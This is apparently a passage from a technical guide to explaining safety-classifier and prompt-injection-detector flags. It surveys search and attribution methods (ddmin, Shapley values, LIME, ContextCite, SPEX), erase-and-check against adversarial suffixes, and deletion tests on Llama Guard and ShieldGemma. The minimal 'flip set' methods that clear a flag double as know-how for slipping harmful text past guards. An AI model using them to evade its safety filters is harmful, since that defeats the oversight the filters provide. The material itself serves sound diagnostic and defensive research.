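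Jia and colleagues used ROUGE-L to measure how closely the wording of PromptLocate's output matched the planted text, with 1 being a perfect match. On OpenPromptInjection, a collection of language tasks, PromptLocate scored between 0.94 and 0.98 for seven types of attack, each tested on 4,900 texts. On AgentDojo, which tests models that use tools, it scored between 0.81 and 0.96. It scored between 0.86 and 0.96 against attacks designed to defeat one of its steps. On a low-end graphics card, it took about 10 seconds for a 76-word prompt and 22 seconds for a 356-word one.

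Methods that ranked segments by their influence, including leave-one-out, scored between 0.21 and 0.78 on OpenPromptInjection. These scores are weak evidence against using leave-one-out to explain a flag, because the test measured each segment's effect on the attacked model's response, while PromptLocate used the detector. Some versions could also choose only one segment, even when the planted text covered several.

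The experiments with individual parts removed are more useful here. These are the scores for one type of attack:

| Detector | Each segment alone | Search over beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Original DataSentinel | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| DataSentinel retrained on segments | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Simpler detector without special training | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The search over beginnings helped a lot with the original DataSentinel, but the simpler detector was still inaccurate with it. Retraining on segments left little for the search to improve in this test. The search helped more in an experiment with product reviews, where Jia and colleagues split the planted text across three of ten reviews. Checking each review alone with the retrained detector missed 32% of the contaminated reviews and wrongly flagged 44% of the clean ones. The search over beginnings reduced these errors to 2% and 1%.

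The retrained detector is no longer the classifier that made the decision, which is a drawback for someone diagnosing a flag. The scores also measure how well PromptLocate recovers the planted text, not which words the original detector relied on. A search meant to explain a particular flag should use the unmodified classifier, even if it handles short segments less reliably.

### Words that lower the score

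A classifier is monotonic if adding text never lowers its score. The invented classifier is not monotonic, since removing "Python" raises its score. Real guards are unlikely to be monotonic either, because a good one should give a lower score when context shows a phrase is harmless.

Binary search can then give a misleading answer. Suppose "Python" subtracts 4 points instead of 2. The full question has a z of 0 and a score of exactly 0.5, which is still flagged. "How do I kill" has a z of 3, so the first flagged beginning ends at word 4. But adding "Python" lowers z to −1, and the flag returns only at word 9, "ignores". A binary search tests the first six words, finds no flag and then tests only longer beginnings, so it ends at "ignores". Removing that word clears the flag, so the answer is a valid flip set, but it contains neither "kill" nor "terminate".

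The rule that a flip set must contain a word from every sufficient set also fails. "Kill" is still sufficient alone, yet deleting only "ignores" clears the flag. A text can contain a sufficient set without triggering the classifier, as "kill a Python process" does with a z of −1.

Exhaustive search still finds the smallest set, and ddmin still returns a 1-minimal set, because both test the relevant texts directly instead of inferring their results. Backward selection also remains valid, but the score may fall below the threshold and rise again as it removes words, so Carter and colleagues continue until no words remain instead of stopping the first time the score drops below it.

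Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, looks for words that preserve a decision in many contexts. It keeps a candidate set of words, randomly replaces the others and measures how often the decision stays the same. The usual target is 95%. In the example where "Python" subtracts 4 points, if each other word has a 50% chance of being replaced by a neutral one, keeping "kill" preserves the flag 75% of the time. The flag clears only when "ignores" is replaced and "Python" is not. Keeping both "kill" and "ignores" preserves the flag every time. Estimating each percentage takes many runs, but the result covers many versions of the text instead of a single shortened one.

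Non-monotonicity also means that an unflagged text can contain a shorter one that would be flagged. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this to defend against attackers who add a string of tokens to a harmful prompt to lower its score. The method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on many shortened versions, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the added string is no longer than the erasure limit, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt.

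If deletions are limited to 20 tokens, checking only those from the end of the prompt requires 20 extra runs, while checking every deletion of consecutive tokens in a 100-token prompt requires 1,810. If each run had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, those 1,810 runs would produce at least one for 84% of harmless prompts. In practice, false flags were much rarer, and the errors are not independent because neighbouring versions are so similar. A small DistilBERT filter still accepted 98.3% of 120 safe prompts with up to 30 tokens erased. Kumar and colleagues had trained it on shortened safe prompts, and they think this is probably why its accuracy fell more slowly than Llama 2's as the number of checks grew.

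Anyone diagnosing a flag from such a system has to find which shortened version triggered it, because the full prompt may score as safe. False flags are also a problem when searching for a trigger, because a search that scores thousands of fragments may find one that the classifier flags by mistake, even if that fragment had little to do with the original decision.

### Which search to use

| Question | Search | Runs for n units |
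|---|---|---|
| Roughly where is a trigger? | Recursive halving | About 2 log₂ n, if some half is always sufficient |
| Which few words are enough for a flag? | ddmin | From 2 log₂ n to n² + 3n |
| Which words would clear the flag? | Repeated binary search over beginnings | About log₂ n + 1 per word found |
| The same, when some words lower the score | ddmin with the test reversed | Up to n² + 3n |
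| Are there several separate triggers? | Sufficient Input Subsets, or ddmin repeated after each removal | About n²/2 per set for the former |
| What is the smallest set for certain? | Exhaustive search by size | All combinations up to the size of the answer |

With fewer than about 50 runs, it is realistic to halve the input by turns and then by sentences, switching to ddmin if neither half triggers the flag. A few hundred runs are usually enough for ddmin on the words of one or two sentences. Backward selection is also practical at that scale, since a 20-word sentence needs 210 runs for its first set. If the size of the set is fixed in advance, another option is a local search that swaps words in and out, such as Hase and colleagues' Parallel Local Search.

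These figures assume that each text gets a stable verdict. A reasoning guard needs repeated samples, because one wrong verdict can send the search into the wrong half for good. If each of 20 verdicts has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 64%. A reasonable compromise is to use few samples when the score is far from the threshold and more when it is close. The most samples should go to the final set and to each version of it with one unit missing or restored.

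## Evidence that is duplicated or spread across turns

Searching for a minimal set of words can find "kill" and "terminate", but it doesn't measure how much each word contributes or how their effects combine. Both matter in a long conversation, where the same evidence may appear several times or build up over several turns.

### Three ways a single deletion can mislead

The first problem is redundancy. In the question about the Python process, removing "kill" or "terminate" alone leaves z at 2, but removing both lowers it to −3. The pairwise interaction measures this difference by comparing four texts:

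I(i, j) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x₋ⱼ) + f(x₋ᵢⱼ)

Here x₋ᵢⱼ is the text without units i and j. For "kill" and "terminate", I = 2 − 2 − 2 + (−3) = −5. For words that raise the score, a negative interaction means they add less together than the sum of what each adds alone.

The second problem is conjunction, where the classifier flags the text only if both words are present. With z = −2 + 4ab, removing either word lowers z from 2 to −2, so leave-one-out gives each an importance of 4. These add up to 8, although the two words together raise z by only 4, because each word gets full credit for an effect that requires both. The interaction is 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 = +4.

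The third problem is context that lowers the score. Leave-one-out correctly gives "Python" an importance of −2, but when a larger unit contains both such a word and a trigger, the word can mask the trigger's effect. Removing the first half of the question, "How do I kill a Python", raises z from 2 to 4, because "terminate" is still there and "Python" is gone. That half therefore appears to make the text safer, although it contains "kill", which is enough for a flag.

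Interactions should be calculated in log-odds. "Ignores" and "Python" have independent effects on z, so their interaction is 2 − 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. Calculated from probabilities, it would be 0.120, but only because the probability scale flattens near 1.

Testing pairs would also fail if the text had a third interchangeable trigger, because removing any two would leave one in place and every pairwise interaction would be zero. Adding the words to an empty text avoids this problem. Either word alone gives a z of 3, both together also give 3, and the empty text gives −2, so the interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + (−2) = −5.

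Repetition may also be rarer in published tests than in real texts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a filter that selects test questions about illustrated documents by masking one page element at a time. The filter kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once on the page, but 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once. A method that looks accurate on questions chosen this way may do worse on a conversation in which the same subject comes up repeatedly.

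### Adding one unit at a time

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, pair leave-one-out with an add-one-in test. The first test removes a span from the full prompt, and the second adds a span to a minimal prompt that only states the task. They measure how much more likely a model is to give an answer that follows the policy than one that violates it, so a risky span has a positive value in the first test and a negative value in the second. For a flag, it is simpler to use the log-odds of "unsafe" and make positive values mean "raises the score" in both tests:

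importance when removed = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

importance when added = f(i alone) − f(empty text)

These are the results for both invented classifiers, along with the Shapley values explained below:

| Word | When removed | When added | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| "terminate" | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| "ignores" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Python" | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −1 | 9 | 4 |
| a | 4 | 0 | 2 |
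| b | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 0 | 4 |

If adding a word has a larger effect than removing it, the word is probably redundant with something else in the text. If removing it has the larger effect, it probably depends on other words to have that effect. If the two effects are the same, the word may add a fixed amount, although opposite interactions with different words can cancel out and give the same result.

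Removing a passage and testing it by itself can each miss relevant text. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each failure with language models that answer questions from documents. If two passages give the release date of a television series, removing one hardly changes the answer. If the model has to work out from "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" that Alice is taller than Charlie, neither statement supports the answer by itself.

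The two tests together take 2n + 2 runs for n units, or 26 for the twelve-word question. With a real guard, a bland message may be a better starting point than an empty one, since guards rarely receive empty messages.

The evidence that this pairing works on real prompts is preliminary. Tang and colleagues used one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and five scenarios, and chose their thresholds by inspection. In a scenario about leaking private data, both tests identified an instruction conveying urgency as harmful. The tests gave different results for a clause labelled "Conflicts", which was mildly protective in the full prompt but harmful alone. Tang and colleagues interpret such differences as signs of interaction.

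### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, combines these two tests with all the cases in between. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one by one in a random order and recording how much each word changes the score when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [f(words before i, and i) − f(words before i)]

The sum runs over all n! orders. "Kill" adds 5 if it comes before "terminate" and nothing if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so both words have a Shapley value of 2.5. "Ignores" always adds 1 and "Python" always subtracts 2. The values sum to 4, the difference between the full text's z of 2 and the empty text's z of −2. Integrated gradients also divides up this total.

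The exact calculation requires a score for every subset of the words, or 4,096 runs for twelve words. Investigators therefore usually average over random orders of the words. For "kill", each order gives either 5 or 0, so the estimate from m orders has a standard error of 2.5/√m. With 25 orders, the standard error is 0.5 and the calculation takes 277 runs. For a 900-word conversation, 25 orders would take 22,477 runs.

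A word's Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of deleting that word. Subtracting the value for "kill", 2.5, from the full question's z of 2 gives −0.5, which suggests that deleting "kill" would clear the flag, but z stays at 2. Shapley values also don't distinguish redundancy from conjunction. "Kill" and "terminate" have equal positive values, and so do a and b, but clearing the flag requires removing both words in the first pair and only one in the second.

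Repetition also lowers each trigger's value. If the question contained six interchangeable triggers, each would get 5/6, or 0.83, and "ignores" would rank first with 1. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging only the largest changes, such as the top 20%. Each of the six triggers comes before the other five in one-sixth of the orders, so its average over the top 20% would be about 4.2. These averages no longer add up to the total, and if the scores are noisy, selecting the largest changes also selects the largest errors. The method is therefore better for finding candidates than for measuring their effects.

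### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

LIME takes a different approach. It removes random sets of words, scores each copy and finds the weighted sum of the remaining words that best predicts the scores. Each word's weight is its importance. If every copy keeps each word with a probability of one half, the best fit for the Python question, given enough copies, is

z ≈ −0.75 + 2.5k + 2.5t + g − 2p

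The weights match the Shapley values, but every prediction is off by 1.25 because a weighted sum can't represent the overlap between "kill" and "terminate". For the full text, the weighted sum predicts 3.25 instead of 2. It explains 74% of the variance in z over all the copies. A poor fit on copies that were not used to calculate the weights can therefore be a sign that the weighted sum leaves something out, although noise in the scores also makes the fit worse.

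The weights depend on how many words are removed from each copy. If each word is kept 90% of the time, "terminate" is usually still present when "kill" is gone, so the weight of "kill" falls from 2.5 to 0.5 and "ignores" ranks first again. Versions of LIME that give more weight to copies resembling the original also tend to give redundant words less weight. Removing about half of the words exposes redundancy better but produces stranger texts.

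*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to find the sentences in a long context that led a language model to make a particular statement. It removes each sentence with a probability of one half, records the log-odds of the original statement, and fits the weights with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. For a guard that writes a verdict, the statement would be the word "unsafe".

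In one example, ContextCite used 32 edited copies of a text with 98 sentences, a third as many as leave-one-out would need. In tests on question answering and summarisation with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, 32 copies were enough to match or outperform leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients. So few runs are enough because only a few sentences usually affect any one statement. But the method also assumes that the sentences' effects add up, as they do in the example, where two sentences are responsible. If a guard responds to a combination of sentences, more copies will make each sentence's weight more precise but still won't show the combination.

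### Looking for combinations in long texts

Testing every pair of words is impractical in a long text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assuming that only a few combinations matter, and it can handle texts with about 1,000 units. In one example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately treat "never" and "fails" as two positive words, while SPEX identifies them as a combination.

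SPEX represents the score as a sum of terms, one for each possible combination of words. This is a Fourier transform for variables with two values. Let K, T, G and P be −1 if "kill", "terminate", "ignores" and "Python" are present, and +1 if they are absent. The invented classifier then becomes

z = 1.25 − 1.25K − 1.25T − 1.25KT − 0.5G + P

A twelve-word text has 4,096 possible terms, but only six are non-zero here. The term KT represents the overlap between "kill" and "terminate", and multiplying its coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of −5. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to select which words to mask. This makes it possible to find the few large terms without scoring every combination.

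SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets equally accurate results with about a tenth as many. It scores randomly masked copies, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the scores, and calculates the terms from the trees instead of the original model. The trees learn quickly because important combinations usually contain smaller combinations that are also important. In two tests, more than 80% of the relevant smaller combinations were also among the most important terms.

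Both invented classifiers have this structure, but a classifier that reacts to an unmatched quotation mark would not. Its score depends on whether exactly one of the two marks is present, and neither mark has an average effect of its own. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their method does worse on such cases and that combinations are harder for people to interpret than a list of important words.

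These experiments used film reviews, questions about documents and captioned images, and none tested either method on a dedicated safety classifier. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that SPEX's developers tested it on only a handful of datasets. It also questions their comparison with human annotations, which listed the relevant evidence without indicating how the pieces combined.

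The approximate costs for a text of 100 units are:

| Method | Runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | One weight per unit |
| Leave-one-out and add-one-in | 202 | Each unit's effect in the full text and alone |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 | Important combinations |
| Shapley values from 25 random orders | 2,477 | Each unit's average effect |
| Removing every unit and every pair | 5,051 | All pairwise interactions in the full text |
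| SPEX | 20,000 | Important combinations |

Starting with leave-one-out and add-one-in tests on sentences or turns seems sensible for most flags. If the two tests give conflicting results, the investigator can measure pairwise interactions among the five or ten units with the largest effects in either test, since ten units have only 45 pairs. The larger methods are more useful when this shortlist doesn't explain the score.

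### Grouping text and making each run cheaper

Scoring groups before individual units also reduces the computation needed. Wang and colleagues split a long context into groups, score each group with a method such as Shapley values, keep the K highest-scoring groups and split those again, repeating until K single texts remain. In one experiment, the method found 89% of the malicious passages an attacker had planted in a collection of documents.

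The choice of K matters when a text has several triggers. If the two halves of the Python question are the groups, the first half has a Shapley value of 0.5 (2.5 for "kill" minus 2 for "Python") and the second half has a value of 3.5. A search that keeps only one group discards the first half and misses "kill".

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines grouping with two other shortcuts for leave-one-out, one of which is caching. A language model processes text from left to right, so an edit doesn't affect its calculations for earlier tokens, and the software can reuse them. This made leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster with almost no change in the results. Caching also works for guards built on such models, but not for encoders like Prompt Guard, where each token's vector also depends on later text.

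The other shortcut is to use a smaller model from the same family. On questions about several documents, importance scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. But a smaller guard may have learned different triggers from the guard that raised the flag, so it is safer to use the smaller guard only to make a shortlist and to confirm the result on the original.

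AttriBoT's grouping assumes that removing a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of removing its sentences individually. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on the same questions. The assumption fails when evidence is redundant. If "kill" and "terminate" are in different sentences of the same paragraph, removing the paragraph lowers z by 5, while removing either sentence alone lowers it by 0. AttriBoT reduces the compute that leave-one-out needs but doesn't fix the cases where leave-one-out misses evidence.

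### Finding the responsible turns in a conversation

Subramanian and colleagues built MTAG-Bench, a collection of 4,167 conversations, to study how evidence builds up across turns. Language models wrote the users' messages, and other models replied. The main part has 1,217 unsafe and 1,217 harmless conversations, averaging about nine user messages each. Many of the harmless conversations share their setting and vocabulary with an unsafe one.

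To label the evidence, the researchers edited the unsafe conversations and replayed them:

1. Find the first reply that a judge model confidently rates as unsafe, and choose up to four user messages that may have led to it.
2. Replace one whole message, or one span within it, with neutral text. A message might become "Can you summarize the main points we have discussed so far?" and a span might become "the general topic being discussed".
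3. Generate the replies again while keeping the other user messages fixed, and measure how much the judge's unsafe score falls.
4. Label the replaced text as strong evidence if the score falls by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if it falls by at least 0.25 but less than 0.40.

They also replaced text they expected to be irrelevant, and kept it as a negative example if the score changed by less than 0.15. They switched off random sampling and discarded any trial in which the unedited conversation did not reproduce the same replies.

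Like leave-one-out, this procedure changes one message or span at a time, so it may fail to label either of two messages that each provide enough evidence for an unsafe reply. In 393 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations, no single message qualified as evidence. Redundancy is one possible reason, but some of these conversations may not have been unsafe. Two human annotators both confirmed the unsafe outcome for 84.2% of the test conversations with strong evidence for a particular span, but for only 41.9% of those that relied on the models' judgement.

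The researchers used the labels to train MTAG-Probe, a separate encoder that represents each turn as a vector, combines the vectors across the conversation, and scores every user message and every word in it. Despite its name, it doesn't read another model's activations. Once trained, it needs only one run per conversation, instead of one for each edit.

A leave-one-turn-out baseline masks each user message in turn and ranks the messages by how much MTAG-Probe's own unsafe score drops. Two annotators read the conversations without seeing either method's choices and marked the messages they considered essential. Both judged 117 test conversations at least partly unsafe. MTAG-Probe's choices included an essential message for each annotator in 99.1% of these, compared with 70.9% for leave-one-turn-out and 34.8% for random choice. All three methods chose the same number of messages.

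The 99.1% figure makes this result look more precise than it is. MTAG-Probe succeeded if it chose one correct message per annotator, and about a quarter of the messages it chose were ones neither annotator considered essential. Agreement with people also measures whether the chosen messages look right to them (plausibility), not whether the classifier relied on those messages (faithfulness).

### Deletion tests on Llama Guard and ShieldGemma

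The deletion tests that Subramanian and colleagues ran on Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are more direct. The tests used MTAG-Probe's ranking of the words in a separate collection of harmful conversations. These are the percentages of flags that cleared:

| Words deleted | Llama Guard (926 flags) | ShieldGemma (1,029 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, ranked by MTAG-Probe | 50.6 | 28.7 |
| 15%, chosen at random | 17.7 | 15.2 |
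| 20%, ranked by MTAG-Probe | 60.8 | 34.7 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 23.3 | 16.7 |

The ranking clearly beat random deletion on both guards, even though MTAG-Probe had learned from other models' behaviour. But 15% of a 900-word conversation is 135 words, so a cleared flag only narrows the search to those words, where the investigator can then look for a minimal flip set. The comparison on these guards did not include leave-one-out, which might have done well because it would have used each guard's own scores.

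Other tests on MTAG-Probe's own verdicts suggest that finding the right messages matters more than finding the right words in them. Deleting the 15% of words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest changed 48.4% of verdicts from unsafe to safe. Deleting spans of the same lengths from random places in the same messages changed 44.0%, and leave-one-turn-out changed 36.8%. Deleting words only from the final message changed 2.2%. Most of the evidence was therefore in earlier messages, and someone who edits only the last one could easily miss it.

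The deletion tests on the two guards used only conversations from a harmful collection, so the results don't show how well the ranking explains flags on harmless text. MTAG-Probe marked at least one message as evidence in 42.2% of 587 harmless conversations designed to look suspicious. Paraphrasing the user's messages lowered its F1 score for identifying the messages that were evidence from 61.9 to 46.9.

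The two guards also often disagreed. Both flagged only 255 of the 1,700 conversations that at least one of them flagged. A ranking that explains one guard's flags may therefore explain another's poorly.

### Re-scoring the transcript or generating new replies

After editing a user's message, the investigator can keep the chatbot's replies or generate new ones. Suppose a user asks "How do I kill a frozen process?" and the chatbot replies "Terminate it in the task manager". The invented classifier gives this conversation a z of 3. If the investigator replaces "kill" with "find" and keeps the reply, z stays at 3 because the reply still contains "terminate". If the chatbot generates a new reply to the edited question, it might say "Look in the task manager", and then z falls to −2.

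Both results are correct. Re-scoring the fixed transcript shows whether the classifier needed the user's word to flag the text it received, while generating new replies shows whether the conversation would have been flagged if the user had written something else. To explain an existing flag, the investigator should start with the fixed transcript. Replies often repeat or rephrase the user's words, so the investigator should look for copies there and remove them together with the original. Subramanian and colleagues deleted only the users' words, which may be one reason about half of Llama Guard's flags remained.

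They also deleted MTAG-Probe's top-ranked 15% of words and then regenerated every later reply. Of the final replies that were unsafe in a replay of the unedited conversation, 84.3% became safe. With random deletion, 49.5% became safe according to one judge model and 43.1% according to another. MTAG-Probe's choices made a large difference, but deleting almost any words can change the course of a conversation, so the 84.3% figure is hard to interpret without the random comparison.

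Even unedited conversations often turned out differently when the researchers generated the replies again. They had labelled all 182 test conversations unsafe, but one judge rated only 99 of the new final replies unsafe and the other only 51. Some of this gap comes from differences between the judges and from mistaken labels. Still, an investigator who generates new replies should replay the original conversation as many times as the edited one, with the same chatbot and settings, and compare how often the classifier flags each.

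## Separating the effect of the evidence from the effect of the edit

Deleting words from a text removes any evidence they contained, but it may also leave a text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, a difference called distribution shift. Either effect can lower the score, so a drop after a deletion doesn't by itself show that the deleted words were evidence.

Suppose the invented classifier also subtracts 1 point from z whenever any word is missing. Deleting "how" or "kill" from the Python question then lowers z from 2 to 1, deleting "ignores" lowers it to 0, and deleting "Python" raises it to 3. Leave-one-out now gives "how" an importance of 1, although the classifier has no specific rule for that word. Subtracting 1 from every importance score recovers the earlier values, but with a real classifier nobody knows how large this penalty is or whether it is the same for every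 deletion.

The problem may be small when the edit deletes a single word, since the BERT classifiers in Pham and colleagues' experiments lost only one to five percentage points of accuracy. It is probably larger when a search deletes almost all of the text to find a sufficient set.

### Questions cut to one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied what happens when one keeps removing the words that seem not to matter. Their procedure, input reduction, has three steps:

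1. Calculate each word's leave-one-out importance, using the model's confidence in its original prediction as the score.
2. Remove the least important word.
3. Repeat with the shortened text, and stop when any further removal would change the prediction.

To save runs, they estimated each word's importance from gradients, and they report that this selected the same words for removal as deleting each word in turn. They also used beam search to find even shorter texts. Beam search follows several reductions at once and can remove any of the five least important words at each step.

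They tested recurrent neural networks on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and answering questions about an image (VQA). They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or image unchanged. The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third.

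In one example, the question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and the answer in the paragraph was his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues then asked people to do the same tasks with either the full or the shortened texts, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The last column shows results after a change to the models' training, explained below. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

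| Task | Full text | Shortened text | Shortened text after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

People also compared each text shortened by input reduction with one of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the input reduction version about half the time, so it looked almost random to them.

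Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. The models had learned to answer complete questions confidently, but they had not been trained to have low confidence on meaningless ones. This can matter from the first word removed, as with the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The accompanying paragraph named practice sites for two teams, so the question was ambiguous without "Broncos". Yet the gradient-based ranking placed "Broncos" as the least important word, and removing it barely changed the model's confidence.

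Importance scores also changed abruptly as the text got shorter. In another question, removing one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A ranking calculated on the full text may therefore no longer hold after a few deletions.

To reduce the problem, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

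The first sum rewards correct answers y to normal inputs x. The second rewards uncertainty about shortened inputs x̃, measured by the entropy H, which is highest when the model assigns all answers equal probability. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. After this training, input reduction stopped earlier, at an average of 4.97 words for SQuAD, 2.20 for SNLI and 2.87 for VQA. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have the same benefit.

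These models are old, but current guards can also be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models and found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. The average gap between WildGuard's confidence and its accuracy was 14.4% on seven ordinary prompt datasets and 34.9% on prompts that attackers had rewritten, which differ a lot from normal input. They did not test shortened texts, but their results give little reason to expect a guard to be less confident about a fragment.

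Like input reduction, searches such as ddmin keep shortening a text as long as the decision stays the same. If ddmin reduces a flagged message to "did", the classifier flags "did" on its own, but this doesn't prove that the word contributed to the original flag. Deleting "did" from the full message tests this more directly, unless something else in the message is also enough to trigger a flag.

### Does it matter why the score fell?

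Hase and colleagues think a common objection to deleting words is too weak. The objection is that when a model's performance falls, researchers can't tell whether the missing information or the distribution shift caused it. Hase and colleagues argue that for one trained model, the cause of a drop is clear, because replacing certain words changed the prediction. The model might have responded differently if it had been trained on such edited texts, but then it would have been a different model.

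They still consider these scores misleading, for a reason that has to do with what people expect an explanation to tell them:

1. People expect an importance score to show how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence for or against a decision.
2. This expectation holds only if the score depends on what the model learned from its training data, and not on accidents such as the random numbers that set its initial weights.
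3. An edited text may contain something that never appeared in the training data, such as a mask token, so the model had no chance to learn how to score it.
4. The model's score for that text therefore depends heavily on its initial weights, the order of its training examples and other choices that its developers did not expect to affect explanations.
5. An importance score calculated from that text reflects these accidents too, so it doesn't tell people what they think it does.

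Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Their example is a BERT model that rates the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token gives the same text for every word, and the model never saw that text in training. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random weights, both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.20. The importance of "awful" is then 0.05 in one copy and 0.75 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

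The argument seems right about this example, but experiments are needed to show how far it applies to real edits. Feng and colleagues fed 150 of their shortened SNLI inputs to a second network with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Random initial weights can't easily explain that much agreement. Both networks had probably learned similar shortcuts from the same data. If so, even a meaningless-looking fragment can reflect something the model learned.

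Whether the argument matters for a flag depends on what the investigator wants to know. An investigator who wants to know which deletion would clear the flag on this classifier can find out by running it, regardless of why the result changes. But a user who hears that a phrase caused the flag will rewrite the message in normal sentences rather than leave a gap, and so needs to know how the classifier treats the phrase in normal text. A developer who plans to retrain the classifier has a similar interest, because accidents of the current training may not recur in the next version.

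### Training a classifier on edited texts

Hase and colleagues also measured how badly different replacement operators disrupt a classifier. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on the SST-2 film reviews, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then used each operator to remove 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded the loss of accuracy. Every operator removed the same tokens, so the researchers took a larger loss to mean that the operator produced text less familiar to the classifier.

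The five operators were attention masking, mask tokens, deletion, zero vectors and marginalisation, which averages over replacement words from a language model. Attention masking and mask tokens did best. The better of the two beat the third-best operator by a maximum that ranged from 1.61 to 5.48 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on SST-2, and zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

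The last result may be due to a change in meaning rather than to unfamiliar text. The new words can express the opposite opinion, as "wonderful" did in the earlier film review, and the original label is then no longer correct. The result is still a reason for caution about using a language model to fill many gaps at once, although doing so improved LIME's results in the earlier retraining tests.

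Hase and colleagues propose to remedy this by including edited texts in the training data. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, models trained this way lost an average of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on unedited text. On edited text, their accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost disappeared.

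The explanations then scored worse on the usual metrics. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best search method's average comprehensiveness fell from 72.78 to 47.80 points. On SNLI, its sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.65 to 14.16. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made it easier to score well, because deletions that pushed the model's confidence towards 0 or 1 were easier to find. So a large drop in a classifier's score after a deletion may be due as much to the classifier's poor handling of fragments as to the importance of the deleted words.

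This training has drawbacks for a safety classifier. It produces a new classifier, and tests on the new one can't explain a flag that the old one raised. The original label may also be wrong for the shortened copy. If a text is unsafe because of one sentence and the copy leaves that sentence out, the training teaches the classifier to flag harmless text. Feng and colleagues avoid the labeling problem by training the model to be uncertain about shortened inputs. A developer who wants a classifier that people can diagnose by deleting text might try that approach first, or relabel the shortened copies.

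Another possibility is to use a guard trained on randomly masked text, such as LLaDA-Guard. Lek and colleagues masked one word at a time and ranked the words by their effect on the unsafe score. Replacing the top-ranked words changed more verdicts to safe than replacing the same number of words chosen by attention. But masking and attention are different ways of ranking words, so the result doesn't show how much training on masked text helped.

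*Noiser* (2025) adds a limited amount of noise to a language model's input instead of deleting words. This should keep the edited input closer to the original, but it presumably requires access to the model's embeddings, which a hosted guard doesn't provide.

### Missingness bias

Distribution shift often pushes predictions in one direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the image changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. This systematic distortion is called missingness bias.

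They measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after random parts of the inputs go missing:

bias = Σ q log(q/p), summed over the classes

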